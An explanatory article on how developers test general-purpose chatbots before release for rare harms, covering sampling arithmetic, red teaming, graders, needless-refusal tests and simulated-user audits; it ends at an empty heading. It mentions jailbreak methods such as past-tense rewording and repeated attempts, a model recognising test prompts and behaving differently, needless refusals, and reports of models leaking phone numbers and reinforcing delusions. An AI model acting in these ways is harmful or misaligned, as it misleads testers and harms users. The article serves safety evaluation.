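# Pre-release testing of general-purpose AI models for rare harms

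## What rare harms are and how a model is tested before release

Before a company releases a new AI model, its staff, and often outside specialists, test it for harmful behaviour. The models discussed here are large language models, which write text in reply to text and power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. These general-purpose models are hard to test because people bring them homework, tax forms, broken code and symptoms, and no tester can anticipate everything that users will type. Anthropic pointed out in *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* that developers may test a model on thousands of examples, while the released model may process billions of queries a day. Tests will therefore probably miss a harm that occurs once in a million replies, even though it will occur every day in public use.

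### Replies as random draws

A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one after another. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, take as their starting point:

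P(reply | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A prompt therefore has many possible answers, some likely and some very unlikely, and each user gets one sampled at random. Suppose a parent asks how much of a fever medicine to give a small child, and at the point where the model states the dose, it gives safe figures a 99.9% probability and a figure ten times too high a 0.1% probability. A tester who sends the prompt once will almost certainly get a safe answer, but if a thousand parents send it, on average one of them will get the dangerous figure. An unlikely token near the start of a reply can do even more damage, because it affects the probabilities of every later token.

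Safety training makes such draws less likely but usually does not rule them out. Freshly trained models often produce undesirable output, and Dorman and colleagues describe later training and guardrails as pushing that output into the tails of the distribution. They expect events that testers could hardly ever observe to occur with some regularity once the public has the model. This expectation rests mostly on multiplying a small probability by a large number of uses, not on measurement. Their own experiments used a very small model trained on children's stories, and one of their two questions was how often it wrote text that is hard to read.

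A turn is one reply by the model within a conversation. The rate of a harm is the share of turns in which it occurs, or the share of conversations where stated. A rare harm is a harmful output that occurs in a very small share of a model's responses, such as a few per 100,000. The unit matters because a conversation can have many turns. If each turn has an independent risk of one in 100,000, a conversation of 20 turns has a risk of about 20 in 100,000.

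A rate also pools prompts that may have little in common. If prompt h makes up a share w(h) of all messages, and the model answers it harmfully with probability p(h), then

rate = Σ w(h) × p(h), summed over all prompts.

Two models can produce harmful replies at the same rate in different ways. One might have a one-in-a-million chance of replying harmfully to every prompt, while the other always replies harmfully to one prompt in a million and never to the rest. A tester needs a great many replies to catch the first model's failures, though almost any prompts will do, whereas a single reply is enough to catch the second's if the tester has the right prompt. Real models presumably have both kinds of failure, which is one reason developers use more than one kind of test.

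### Leaked details and dangerous advice

One well-documented kind of rare harm is a reply that discloses a private person's details. Gizmodo (2026), drawing on reporting by Eileen Guo in *MIT Technology Review*, described a software developer in Israel who started getting customer-service calls after Gemini gave out his number. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (November 2026) describes a Spanish engineer who received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months after Gemini Flash and ChatGPT gave his private number to customers of pharmacies and other businesses. Eight contacts are very few compared with billions of replies a day. They could come from a tiny risk spread over many queries, or from a rare query about one pharmacy, answered with the wrong number nearly every time. In either case, the person harmed took no part in the conversation,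 and the user had no reason to doubt the answer.

Dangerous medical or self-harm advice is another kind. It can appear in one turn, like the wrong dose above, or build up slowly. Brinsa's *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow* recounts a lawsuit filed in California over GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. According to the suit, a man told ChatGPT that he had bipolar disorder, identified his medication and said he feared he was having a delusion. The model allegedly affirmed the delusion and kept doing so as his language became suicidal, and even after he survived an overdose. These are one side's allegations, retold on a commentary site, so they are weak evidence about what happened. But they illustrate a difficulty that OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Its testers used conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals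 the user's intent, though the whole conversation can. Counting harmful turns is not well suited to measuring this kind of harm.

### Multiplying the rate by the volume

In June 2025, users of ChatGPT's consumer plans sent about 2.6 billion messages a day, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. Each message normally gets one reply. For a harm with a rate of one in a million, that gives

1/1,000,000 × 2,627,000,000 ≈ 2,600 harmful replies a day,

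or close to a million a year. A test of 10,000 replies would contain, on average, one hundredth of a harmful reply.

The message count is more than a year old and almost certainly too low for today. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT. In a sample of accounts opened since October 2025, OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. The 2025 count also leaves out business and education plans.

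On the other hand, the product is a count of harmful replies, not of injured people. Many users ignore bad advice or never dial the number. Developers also run filters outside the model that block some replies before users see them. OpenAI ran the content tests in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) with those outer safeguards switched off to check the model's own behaviour, so a reply that failed such a test might not have reached a user.

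The rate of a harm also depends on which messages are counted in the denominator. If one message in a hundred concerns health, one dangerous medical answer per million messages of all kinds is one per 10,000 health messages.

### Severity, and who is looking for the harm

The rate of a harm doesn't measure its severity. A chatbot that misquotes a train time once in a thousand replies will annoy a lot of people. One that encourages a suicidal user once in a hundred million replies would do so about 26 times a day at ChatGPT's 2025 volume, and few developers would accept that just because the rate is low. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI recommends targeted tests for rare but severe risks, and replaying real conversations for the range of problems that users are likely to meet.

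Severity also varies within one type of harm. The Spanish engineer got unwanted calls. If a chatbot had given the engineer's number to a violent former partner, the consequences could have been much worse, even though the output would have been identical.

Some harms reach ordinary users by accident, as with the pharmacy customer, while others occur because somebody seeks them out, as the former partner did. Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva at the University of Washington are studying how people can use chatbots to find personal information about individuals, according to the university's Security and Privacy Research Lab's notice *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026). If the model would normally refuse, a determined user may try a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's training to refuse.

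For accidental harms, the rate in ordinary use is the number a developer most needs. It is a poor guide to harms that people seek, because an attacker chooses the prompt and can try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in a thousand independent attempts is about 63%. An attacker who learns from each refusal should succeed more often than that. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that looks entirely ineffective because it fails in thousands of test attempts, but works after a million attempts in public use. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, the model passes at a budget of n attacks only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n of them.

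### The usual order of checks

Testers call the model under test for release the candidate model, and the real conversations that users have with a released model production traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, name two aims that pre-release tests generally serve. One is to see how the candidate model responds under stress, in situations that have a very small chance of occurring in production traffic. The other is to find out what kinds of misbehaviour the model is prone to, including new ones, and how often each will occur. The checks below serve these aims in different proportions, and they run roughly in this order:

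1. Testers run a fixed prompt set, a list of prompts written or selected in advance, on each new model and grade the replies, to learn whether it handles known hard cases better or worse than its predecessor.
2. In red teaming, people or other AI models deliberately search for inputs that make the model behave harmfully, and so find out whether anyone can obtain a given harm from it, and how.
3. Researchers estimate low rates by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a small test, which addresses how likely a harm is when the test is too small to contain it.
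4. The developer replays the openings of past real conversations and lets the candidate model write the next reply, to forecast how often each harm would occur in ordinary use.
5. Release to small groups first, with a check before each enlargement, shows whether anything goes wrong with real users that the earlier checks missed, while few people are exposed.
6. Monitoring after release answers how often the harm in fact occurs, and whether the forecasts were right.

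The order is less strict in practice. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing, counted in A100-class chips, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across many different harmful requests). It planned to continue automated red teaming after the launch.

The checks also cannot replace one another. OpenAI does not expect its replay method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At the 2025 message volume, a harm just below that rate would occur about 13,000 times a day. To test for such rare harms, the developer has to search for prompts that trigger them or estimate their rate indirectly.

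### System cards

Much of what outsiders know about these checks comes from system cards, the documents that developers publish with their models to report tests and results. OpenAI collects its cards and later addenda on a page called *Deployment safety*. The card for GPT-5.6, a family of three models from July 2026, covers disallowed content, jailbreaks, health questions, made-up facts, bias, and dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. It also includes some results from outside testers. Cards can change after publication. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and had revised it several times by the end of the month, once to correct health scores after finding that the test was misconfigured.

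The error rates in a card can measure different things. On a fixed set of hard prompts about hate and harassment, GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the family, gave a disallowed reply 1.8% of the time. The same card includes a replay forecast that graders would mark about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns in production traffic as harassment, a rate some 200 times lower. OpenAI built the hard set around cases that its earlier models had not handled well, and warns that error rates on it do not represent average traffic. The hard set is useful for comparing models within one card. Comparing across cards is riskier because OpenAI changes its policies, graders and datasets over time, so a better score in a newer card may partly reflect a different test.

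## What a test without failures proves

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 prompts through a candidate model and the graders find no harmful replies. The true rate of harmful replies could be zero, but it could also be one in a million, since a model with that rate would pass this test about nine times out of ten. A clean result therefore can't establish that the rate is zero, but it makes high rates implausible, and a short calculation gives a cutoff.

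### The rule of three

Let p be the rate of a harm, and let testers collect n replies, each an independent draw with the same chance p of being harmful. One reply is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

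p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Doctors have long used it for complications they have not yet seen, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons. Two OpenAI researchers apply the same arithmetic to chatbots in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). They calculate that a failure rate of roughly 0.003% gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in 100,000 sampled replies.

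The table uses ChatGPT's June 2025 volume of 2.6 billion replies a day.

| Replies tested, none harmful | 95% upper bound on the rate | Harmful replies a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 per 100,000 | 7,800,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 per 100,000 | 78,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.1 per 100,000 | 2,600 |

Testers would need 7.8 billion replies with no harmful ones among them, as many as three full days of public traffic, to bring the last column down to one harmful reply a day.

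A model whose rate of harmful replies is at or above the bound of 3/n would pass the test without a failure no more than 5% of the time. The actual rate may be far lower than the bound. The probability that it lies below 3/n is not necessarily 95%, because that also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand. If the test produces a single harmful reply, it still gives a bound, but the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

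One can also fix the size of the test and calculate how often a bad model would pass. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) does this for several public prompt sets, including AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. A model that fails on one prompt in a hundred would have only a 0.5% chance of getting through AdvBench without a failure. The chance rises to 59% if the model fails on one prompt in a thousand, and to 99.5% if it fails on one in 100,000.

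Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, argues from this that small prompt sets are better evidence about common failures than critics allow, but much weaker evidence about rare ones. A tester might think a model is equally likely to fail once in 100 prompts or once in 200. After 520 clean replies, the probability of the higher rate should drop from 50% to about 7%. If the choice is between once in 1,000 and once in 2,000, the same result lowers the probability only to about 43%.

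### Noticing an unknown kind of failure

The rule of three assumes that testers know what they are looking for and recognise it the first time. That is reasonable for a leaked phone number. But if nobody has described a kind of failure yet, a reviewer may dismiss a single odd reply as noise and see a pattern only after several similar ones. This raises the detection threshold, the lowest failure rate that a test of a given size can reliably reveal, above 3/n.

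OpenAI worked this out for GPT-5.4, a model it released in March 2026. Williams and colleagues preregistered a hypothesis, meaning that they filed it before looking at the outcome data, that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above a detectable rate. They checked it on about 700,000 conversations from the weeks after the release, though the calculation is the same for a test before release. They assumed that their audit would always recognise a new kind of failure that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and that there would be at most ten new kinds. They accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them. Shared among ten kinds, that leaves each one a 0.5% chance of escaping, so the threshold θ solves

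P(fewer than 10 occurrences in 700,000 conversations, at rate θ) = 0.05/10 = 0.005.

The rate is about 2.86 per 100,000, which would produce an average of 20 occurrences in the sample. The actual number varies by chance, so the average has to be about 20 to give a 99.5% chance of ten or more.

For a known failure, the rule of three would have given a bound of 0.43 per 100,000 from the same sample. The threshold for a new kind of failure is higher, at 2.86 per 100,000, mostly because it requires ten occurrences. Even with only one possible new kind and the full 5% allowance, it would be 2.24. At 2.6 billion replies a day, a new kind of failure just under the 2.86 threshold could occur about 74,000 times a day.

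The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the audit never misses a failure that occurs ten times. The only evidence Williams and colleagues had for it was that the audit would have caught one fairly common behaviour in an earlier model.

The allowance for ten kinds matters because each kind is another chance to miss something. If ten kinds of failure each occur, independently, at exactly the rule-of-three rate, a test has a 40% chance of missing at least one. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, give the corrected bound for M possible kinds when one sighting is enough:

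ln(M/0.05)/n

The bound is 5.3/n for ten kinds of failure and 9.9/n for a thousand, so making the list a hundred times longer less than doubles it. But Colombi and colleagues prove that if the number of kinds has no limit, no useful bound can depend on the sample size and confidence level alone. For any proposed bound, there could be so many kinds of failure at that rate that the sample would probably miss one. Testers can still calculate a bound from the data by using the average number of kinds found in each sampled unit. Colombi and colleagues did so for mutations in tumours, where new variants kept appearing as the sample grew.

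For chatbots, the number of kinds of failure depends partly on how reviewers define them. They might count "wrong medical advice" as one kind, or count "wrong dose for a child" and "dangerous combination of drugs" as two. If they define kinds narrowly, each one has to reach ten occurrences separately.

### Comparing two models

Developers also want to know whether a candidate model is safer than the model it will replace. Suppose the old model produces some harm in 10 of every 100,000 turns and the new one in 5. Both observed counts will vary by chance, and testers need enough turns to tell the real difference from that variation. A standard formula for the number of turns from each model is

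n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.00005, the formula gives about 470,000 turns per model, or about 940,000 turns to grade across both models.

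In that many turns, testers would expect about 47 harmful replies from the old model and 24 from the new one. The precision of the comparison depends much more on these counts than on the number of turns, so a harm a hundred times as common needs a test about a hundredth as long. Kaur gives 4,670 prompts per model as the number needed to tell a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate. Testers can sometimes use fewer prompts by giving both models the same ones, provided the two models tend to fail on the same prompts.

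Public prompt sets are too small to detect improvements reliably, even at these higher rates. Kaur simulated comparisons on eight of them, which had 250 to 2,100 prompts each. The chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% ranged from 15% to 59%. On a set of 500 prompts, a developer would expect five failures from the old model and two or three from the new one, so the new model could easily fail more often by chance.

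### Where chatbot tests depart from the formulas

All of this arithmetic treats replies as independent draws from the conditions of public use. Tests of chatbots seldom meet that description.

Testers often sample several replies to each prompt, because the model may answer differently each time. But if a prompt produced a safe answer four times, the fifth answer will probably be safe too, so it adds less information than an answer to a new prompt would. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If testers sample m replies per prompt, and ρ measures how strongly the replies to one prompt tend to be harmful or harmless together (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are always the same), then

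design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

and the effective sample size is the number of replies divided by the design effect. Take 10,000 prompts with ten replies each and ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the 100,000 replies are worth about 53,000 independent ones. The rule-of-three bound rises from 3 per 100,000 to about 5.7. Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into such a formula is only a rough approximation, and recommends a statistical model that represents the correlation directly.

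ρ depends on how failures are spread over prompts. If every prompt has the same risk, ρ is 0 and repeated samples are as informative as new prompts. If a few prompts always fail and the rest never do, ρ is 1 and repeated samples add no information. Testers can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, because the results don't vary. Counting prompts instead of replies is the cautious choice, and in the example it gives a bound of 30 per 100,000. Prompts that testers generate from a common template raise the same problem, because they are more alike than independent draws.

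Testers do not always report what they counted. In the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, Anthropic reported a response more harmful than a standard refusal for four of 328 prompts. Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. If one harmful reply was enough to flag a prompt, there could have been 4 to 20 harmful replies, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. Kaur looked at nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the disclosures included the information about correlation that a reader would need.

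Test prompts also differ from the messages users send. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of textual similarity, prompts within the test sets scored about 0.18 or 0.19 against one another but less than 0.06 against the real queries. This difference matters more than a correction to the sample size, because a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no limit on the failure rate in another unless the two rates are related. Ten thousand refusals of requests for bomb-making instructions don't show how often the model misstates a child's dose of medicine. Kaur adds that the real queries came from ordinary use, so the test sets may still resemble what attackers type. A model may also recognise a test prompt as a test and behave differently.

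The remaining difficulty is that testers can't measure what share of a chatbot's meaningful prompts they have covered. Programmers can measure what share of a program's lines their tests have run because they have the whole program in front of them, but a chatbot's testers have no complete list of prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but nobody can list the meaningful ones. Testers can list topics instead and check that each has some prompts, but the list contains only topics they thought of. A good answer to one wording also doesn't guarantee a good answer to another. Published jailbreaks have worked by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

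Random sampling partly solves this problem. If testers draw prompts at random from production traffic, they don't need a list of possible inputs, because common situations turn up in proportion to their use, and the rule of three applies to that traffic. But the sample doesn't cover what users will do with a new feature next month, and it misses most very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million would have only about a 10% chance of including it. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that forecasts extrapolated from a sample can also be too low when the test set misses a rare kind of failure.

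### The 1993 argument about safety-critical software

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. The best-known requirement for civil airliners allowed fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Two 1993 papers argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that complex software met such a standard.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated how long it would take to see a highly reliable system fail. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Engineers would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

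Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to shorten testing. One uses reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers find and fix its faults. Using data from six programs, Butler and Finelli calculated that finding just the last fault keeping each program from the target failure rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

The other shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. However, Knight and Leveson had tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. The same objection applies to a chatbot with a filter outside the model. A developer can multiply the model's failure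 rate by the filter's miss rate only if the two fail independently, and an oddly worded request may well make both fail.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run for t hours will survive another s hours is

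t / (t + s).

After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of another thousand without one is 50%. By the same calculation, a model that has given 3 million harmless replies has about a 0.1% chance of giving 2.6 billion replies in a day without a harmful one.

The observer can gain more confidence only from other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered several kinds and found that each helped a little. One is the developer's record. If all n products made with a method have succeeded, an observer with no earlier opinion should put the next one's chance of success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is still only 11 in 12 after ten successes. This estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody had a good way to measure resemblance for software. Mathematical proofs can rule out some faults, but they concern a formal description of the system, which may not match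 the system in use. Combining a good record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, though in their analysis the improvement was not dramatic.

### What can supplement a clean test

How far the 1993 argument applies to chatbots depends on the failure rate to be ruled out. Chatbots are not expected to give fewer than one bad answer per billion hours. Showing that an ordinary harm occurs less than once in a million replies takes 3 million clean replies, which is a large but feasible test. Showing that a harm occurs less than once in a billion replies takes 3 billion. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. In their example, a system that receives one input a month would need 16 days of testing. ChatGPT is at the opposite extreme, with about 30,000 messages a second in 2025.

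In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still thought the message of their first paper, published twenty years earlier, was valid. They noted that cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible, and that doubt had shifted to the test equipment and to whatever decides if an output is correct. For chatbots that is the grader, whose error rate can easily exceed the rate of the harm. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers could show, since the limit depends on the system and on the other evidence available.

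Some of that evidence can come from the design. A chatbot with no connection to a company's customer database cannot look up a customer's record, however a user words the request. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish such evidence, which bears on the "probability of perfection" (the chance that a fault is absent), from evidence that failures are infrequent. It is more useful for particular routes to harm than for a model's replies as a whole, since a model has some chance of producing almost any reply. Designers can also rely less on the software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

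The calculation can also include earlier knowledge. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, an article on estimating the chance of events that have not yet happened, recommends using all the available information and reporting the full range of uncertainty. It warns that a deliberately cautious 95% bound can backfire when used in a later decision. A developer can draw on how often the previous model failed, but the new model may have faults that its predecessor lacked, and for very low rates the conclusion may rest almost entirely on the earlier belief. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, an observer who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but tests for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million-hour figure before testing begins.

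A targeted search can provide stronger evidence than passive testing. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that produces the harm 90% of the time if the model is unsafe and 10% of the time if its risk is acceptable. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed prompt set, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much between a failure rate of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure the real figures, the first by running the same campaign on a model known to have the flaw. Kaur found that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

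## Fixed prompt sets and the graders that score them

Much of the routine testing of a new model uses fixed prompt sets. A grader decides whether each of the model's responses is harmful. The grader can be a person but is usually another AI model, because experts could hardly read thousands of responses for every new version.

### From a written policy to a percentage

One well-documented example is OpenAI's test of ChatGPT's replies in mental-health conversations. In October 2025, the company updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to handle sensitive conversations better, and compared the new version with August's.

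Such a test starts with a written policy that defines a harmful reply, because "dangerous advice" is too vague to grade. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, worked with more than 30 clinical experts to define 14 behaviours for the mental-health tests it published in August 2026. Half have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The rest are less clear-cut. One example is helping with a story about suicide when the details suggest the user is writing about themselves. Policies can also depend on the user. OpenAI sets stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders for users it believes to be under 18, so a teenager's test can fail a reply that would be acceptable for an adult.

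Next, testers collect prompts. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes an OpenAI mental-health set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. A prompt in a set like this can be a whole conversation ending with the user's latest message, which the candidate model has to answer. Sets become less useful as models improve. OpenAI introduced its current sets, called Production Benchmarks, because recent models did so well on the older ones that the scores no longer showed much progress.

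The model then answers each prompt. OpenAI switches off its outer safeguards for this step. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a similar practice. Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm tests without the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer adds to conversations in its app.

Testing a model without its system prompt can change the result. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the models had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the app's system prompt had largely fixed the problem. People who used the same models through another company's product might not have had that protection. However, Transluce compared developers' own apps with the versions they sell to programmers and found that the apps were not generally safer, except that they showed banners pointing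 to sources of help.

For the October test, OpenAI had AI models grade the replies. The web version of its system-card addendum, *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*, calls the measure "not_unsafe". A reply passes if it contains nothing that the relevant policy disallows, so a useless reply can pass.

Medical tests often use a rubric that gives points for each thing a good answer should include. HealthBench, a public test of health answers, works this way, so longer answers have more chances to collect points. To correct for this, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 on HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians' questions. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7, still ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 60.5. Answers also lose points for leaving out something useful, so Astra's score doesn't mean that a third of its answers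 were dangerous.

The final step is to report a percentage. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, the mental-health score rose from 27.3% for the August model to 92.6% for the October one. If the set had 1,000 independent conversations, the 95% margin of error on the second figure would be

1.96 × √(0.926 × 0.074 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points,

so chance can't explain the improvement. It could explain the fall in the extremism score in the same table, from 93.3% to 92.5%, if that set was of similar size.

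Human experts also found an improvement, though a smaller one. In a sample of 677, they judged that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o in difficult mental-health conversations. In the automated test, failures fell by about 90% compared with the August GPT-5. Because the baselines differ, the gap doesn't prove that the automated graders were lenient, but it suggests that 90% is a poor estimate of how much better clinicians would find the replies.

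### Tests for needless refusal

Developers also run a second set of prompts that a model ought to answer, because a model that refused every message would do very well on many tests of harmful requests. Such a model would also turn away a parent who asks how much fever medicine is safe for a child, and that refusal could itself do harm.

Sets of harmful and harmless prompts are most informative when the prompts in one resemble those in the other. A question about the maximum daily dose of a painkiller shares much of its vocabulary with a request for help with an overdose. A model that merely reacts to certain words will either refuse the question or comply with the request.

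In its card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reported high rates of harmless replies to single harmful requests and one of the lowest rates of needless refusal of benign requests among recent models. It also found a problem that neither rate would reveal. In harm-reduction contexts, where the aim is to make a risky activity less dangerous, Opus 5's replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable. OpenAI plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on the trade-off between them. OpenAI also checks for excessive or judgmental caveats, which can make an answer less useful without amounting to a refusal.

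Even a small rise in needless refusals affects many people, because harmless questions are far more common than dangerous ones. Suppose a model answers 100 of every million health questions dangerously. A stricter version prevents 50 of those answers but also refuses another 0.5% of the harmless questions, which turns away about 5,000 people. A developer might accept that if the 50 answers could have killed someone, but probably not if they were only slightly misleading.

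Reporting good and bad behaviour separately also helps. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 points for avoiding harm and 15.9 points for being helpful, so averaging the two scores would hide much of the difference in safety.

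Most mental-health tests have focused on emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open test developed with more than 80 licensed experts that also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships. A model trained only to pass emergency tests might send someone to a crisis line after a bad day at work. By October, OpenAI had included MentalHealthBench in its card for *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

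### Conversations with simulated users

A fixed prompt tests only the next reply, even if the prompt contains a long conversation. An earlier model wrote the previous replies, so the test can't show whether the candidate model's own replies would have led to the same point in the conversation.

That matters for harms that build up. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, imagine a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply passes a standard safety test, but together they gradually make the student more dependent on the companion. Warmth that seems harmless in one exchange can lead to an unhealthy attachment. Some behaviours also appear only after several turns.

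In *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe* (Frances, 2026), an interview by a psychiatrist, the software researchers Monperrus and Stenqvist describe how a chatbot might harm a user without using any forbidden phrase. When a user feels that nobody cares about them, a good therapist acknowledges the feeling and asks what lies behind it. A poor chatbot agrees that nobody understands the user and adds that it is there for them, which could deepen the user's isolation if repeated dozens of times. Monperrus and Stenqvist want tests of 20, 50 or 100 exchanges. They are developing a testing tool to sell to AI companies and had not yet validated it with clinicians, so their example is better read as a plausible mechanism than as evidence of how often the harm occurs.

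To test for such harm, researchers write a profile of a vulnerable user, including the user's condition, aims and way of speaking. An AI model plays the user, sending the first message and responding to the candidate model's replies, until the conversation ends or reaches a set length. A grader then scores the conversation. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) follow this procedure in VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal.

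*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, including depression and psychosis, with six things a user might want from the conversation. Each of nine chatbots had three conversations with each simulated user, for a total of 810. According to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health), concerning behaviour was most common with users who had psychosis or mania and least common with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. No conversation ran longer than ten turns, so the study couldn't detect harm that takes weeks to develop.

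Transluce tested 77 versions of models from eight developers in more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide. The remaining problems mostly arose when the model treated a user's situation as a practical task, such as writing a farewell note. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said in Axios' *Study* (2026).

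The 50,000 conversations average about 650 per model version, or roughly four per simulated user. As with repeated replies to one prompt, the precision of a model's score therefore depends heavily on the number of profiles. Using the same profiles for every model makes comparisons fairer, and simulating the users means nobody in a real crisis has to take part.

It is harder to establish whether simulated users behave like real ones. Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real mental-health conversations to make its simulated users more realistic, but it also designed many of them as difficult edge cases. OpenAI describes the simulated users in its tests as realistic yet adversarial. A model could do badly with such users and still rarely harm real users.

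Scores from these tests can also have different denominators. OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies, whereas Transluce's figures for delusions are shares of conversations. If 99% of a model's messages are safe and failures are independent, about 18% of conversations with 20 replies will contain at least one failure. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower the share, but there could still be harm in a sizeable minority of long conversations.

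### Why the score is not a rate in use

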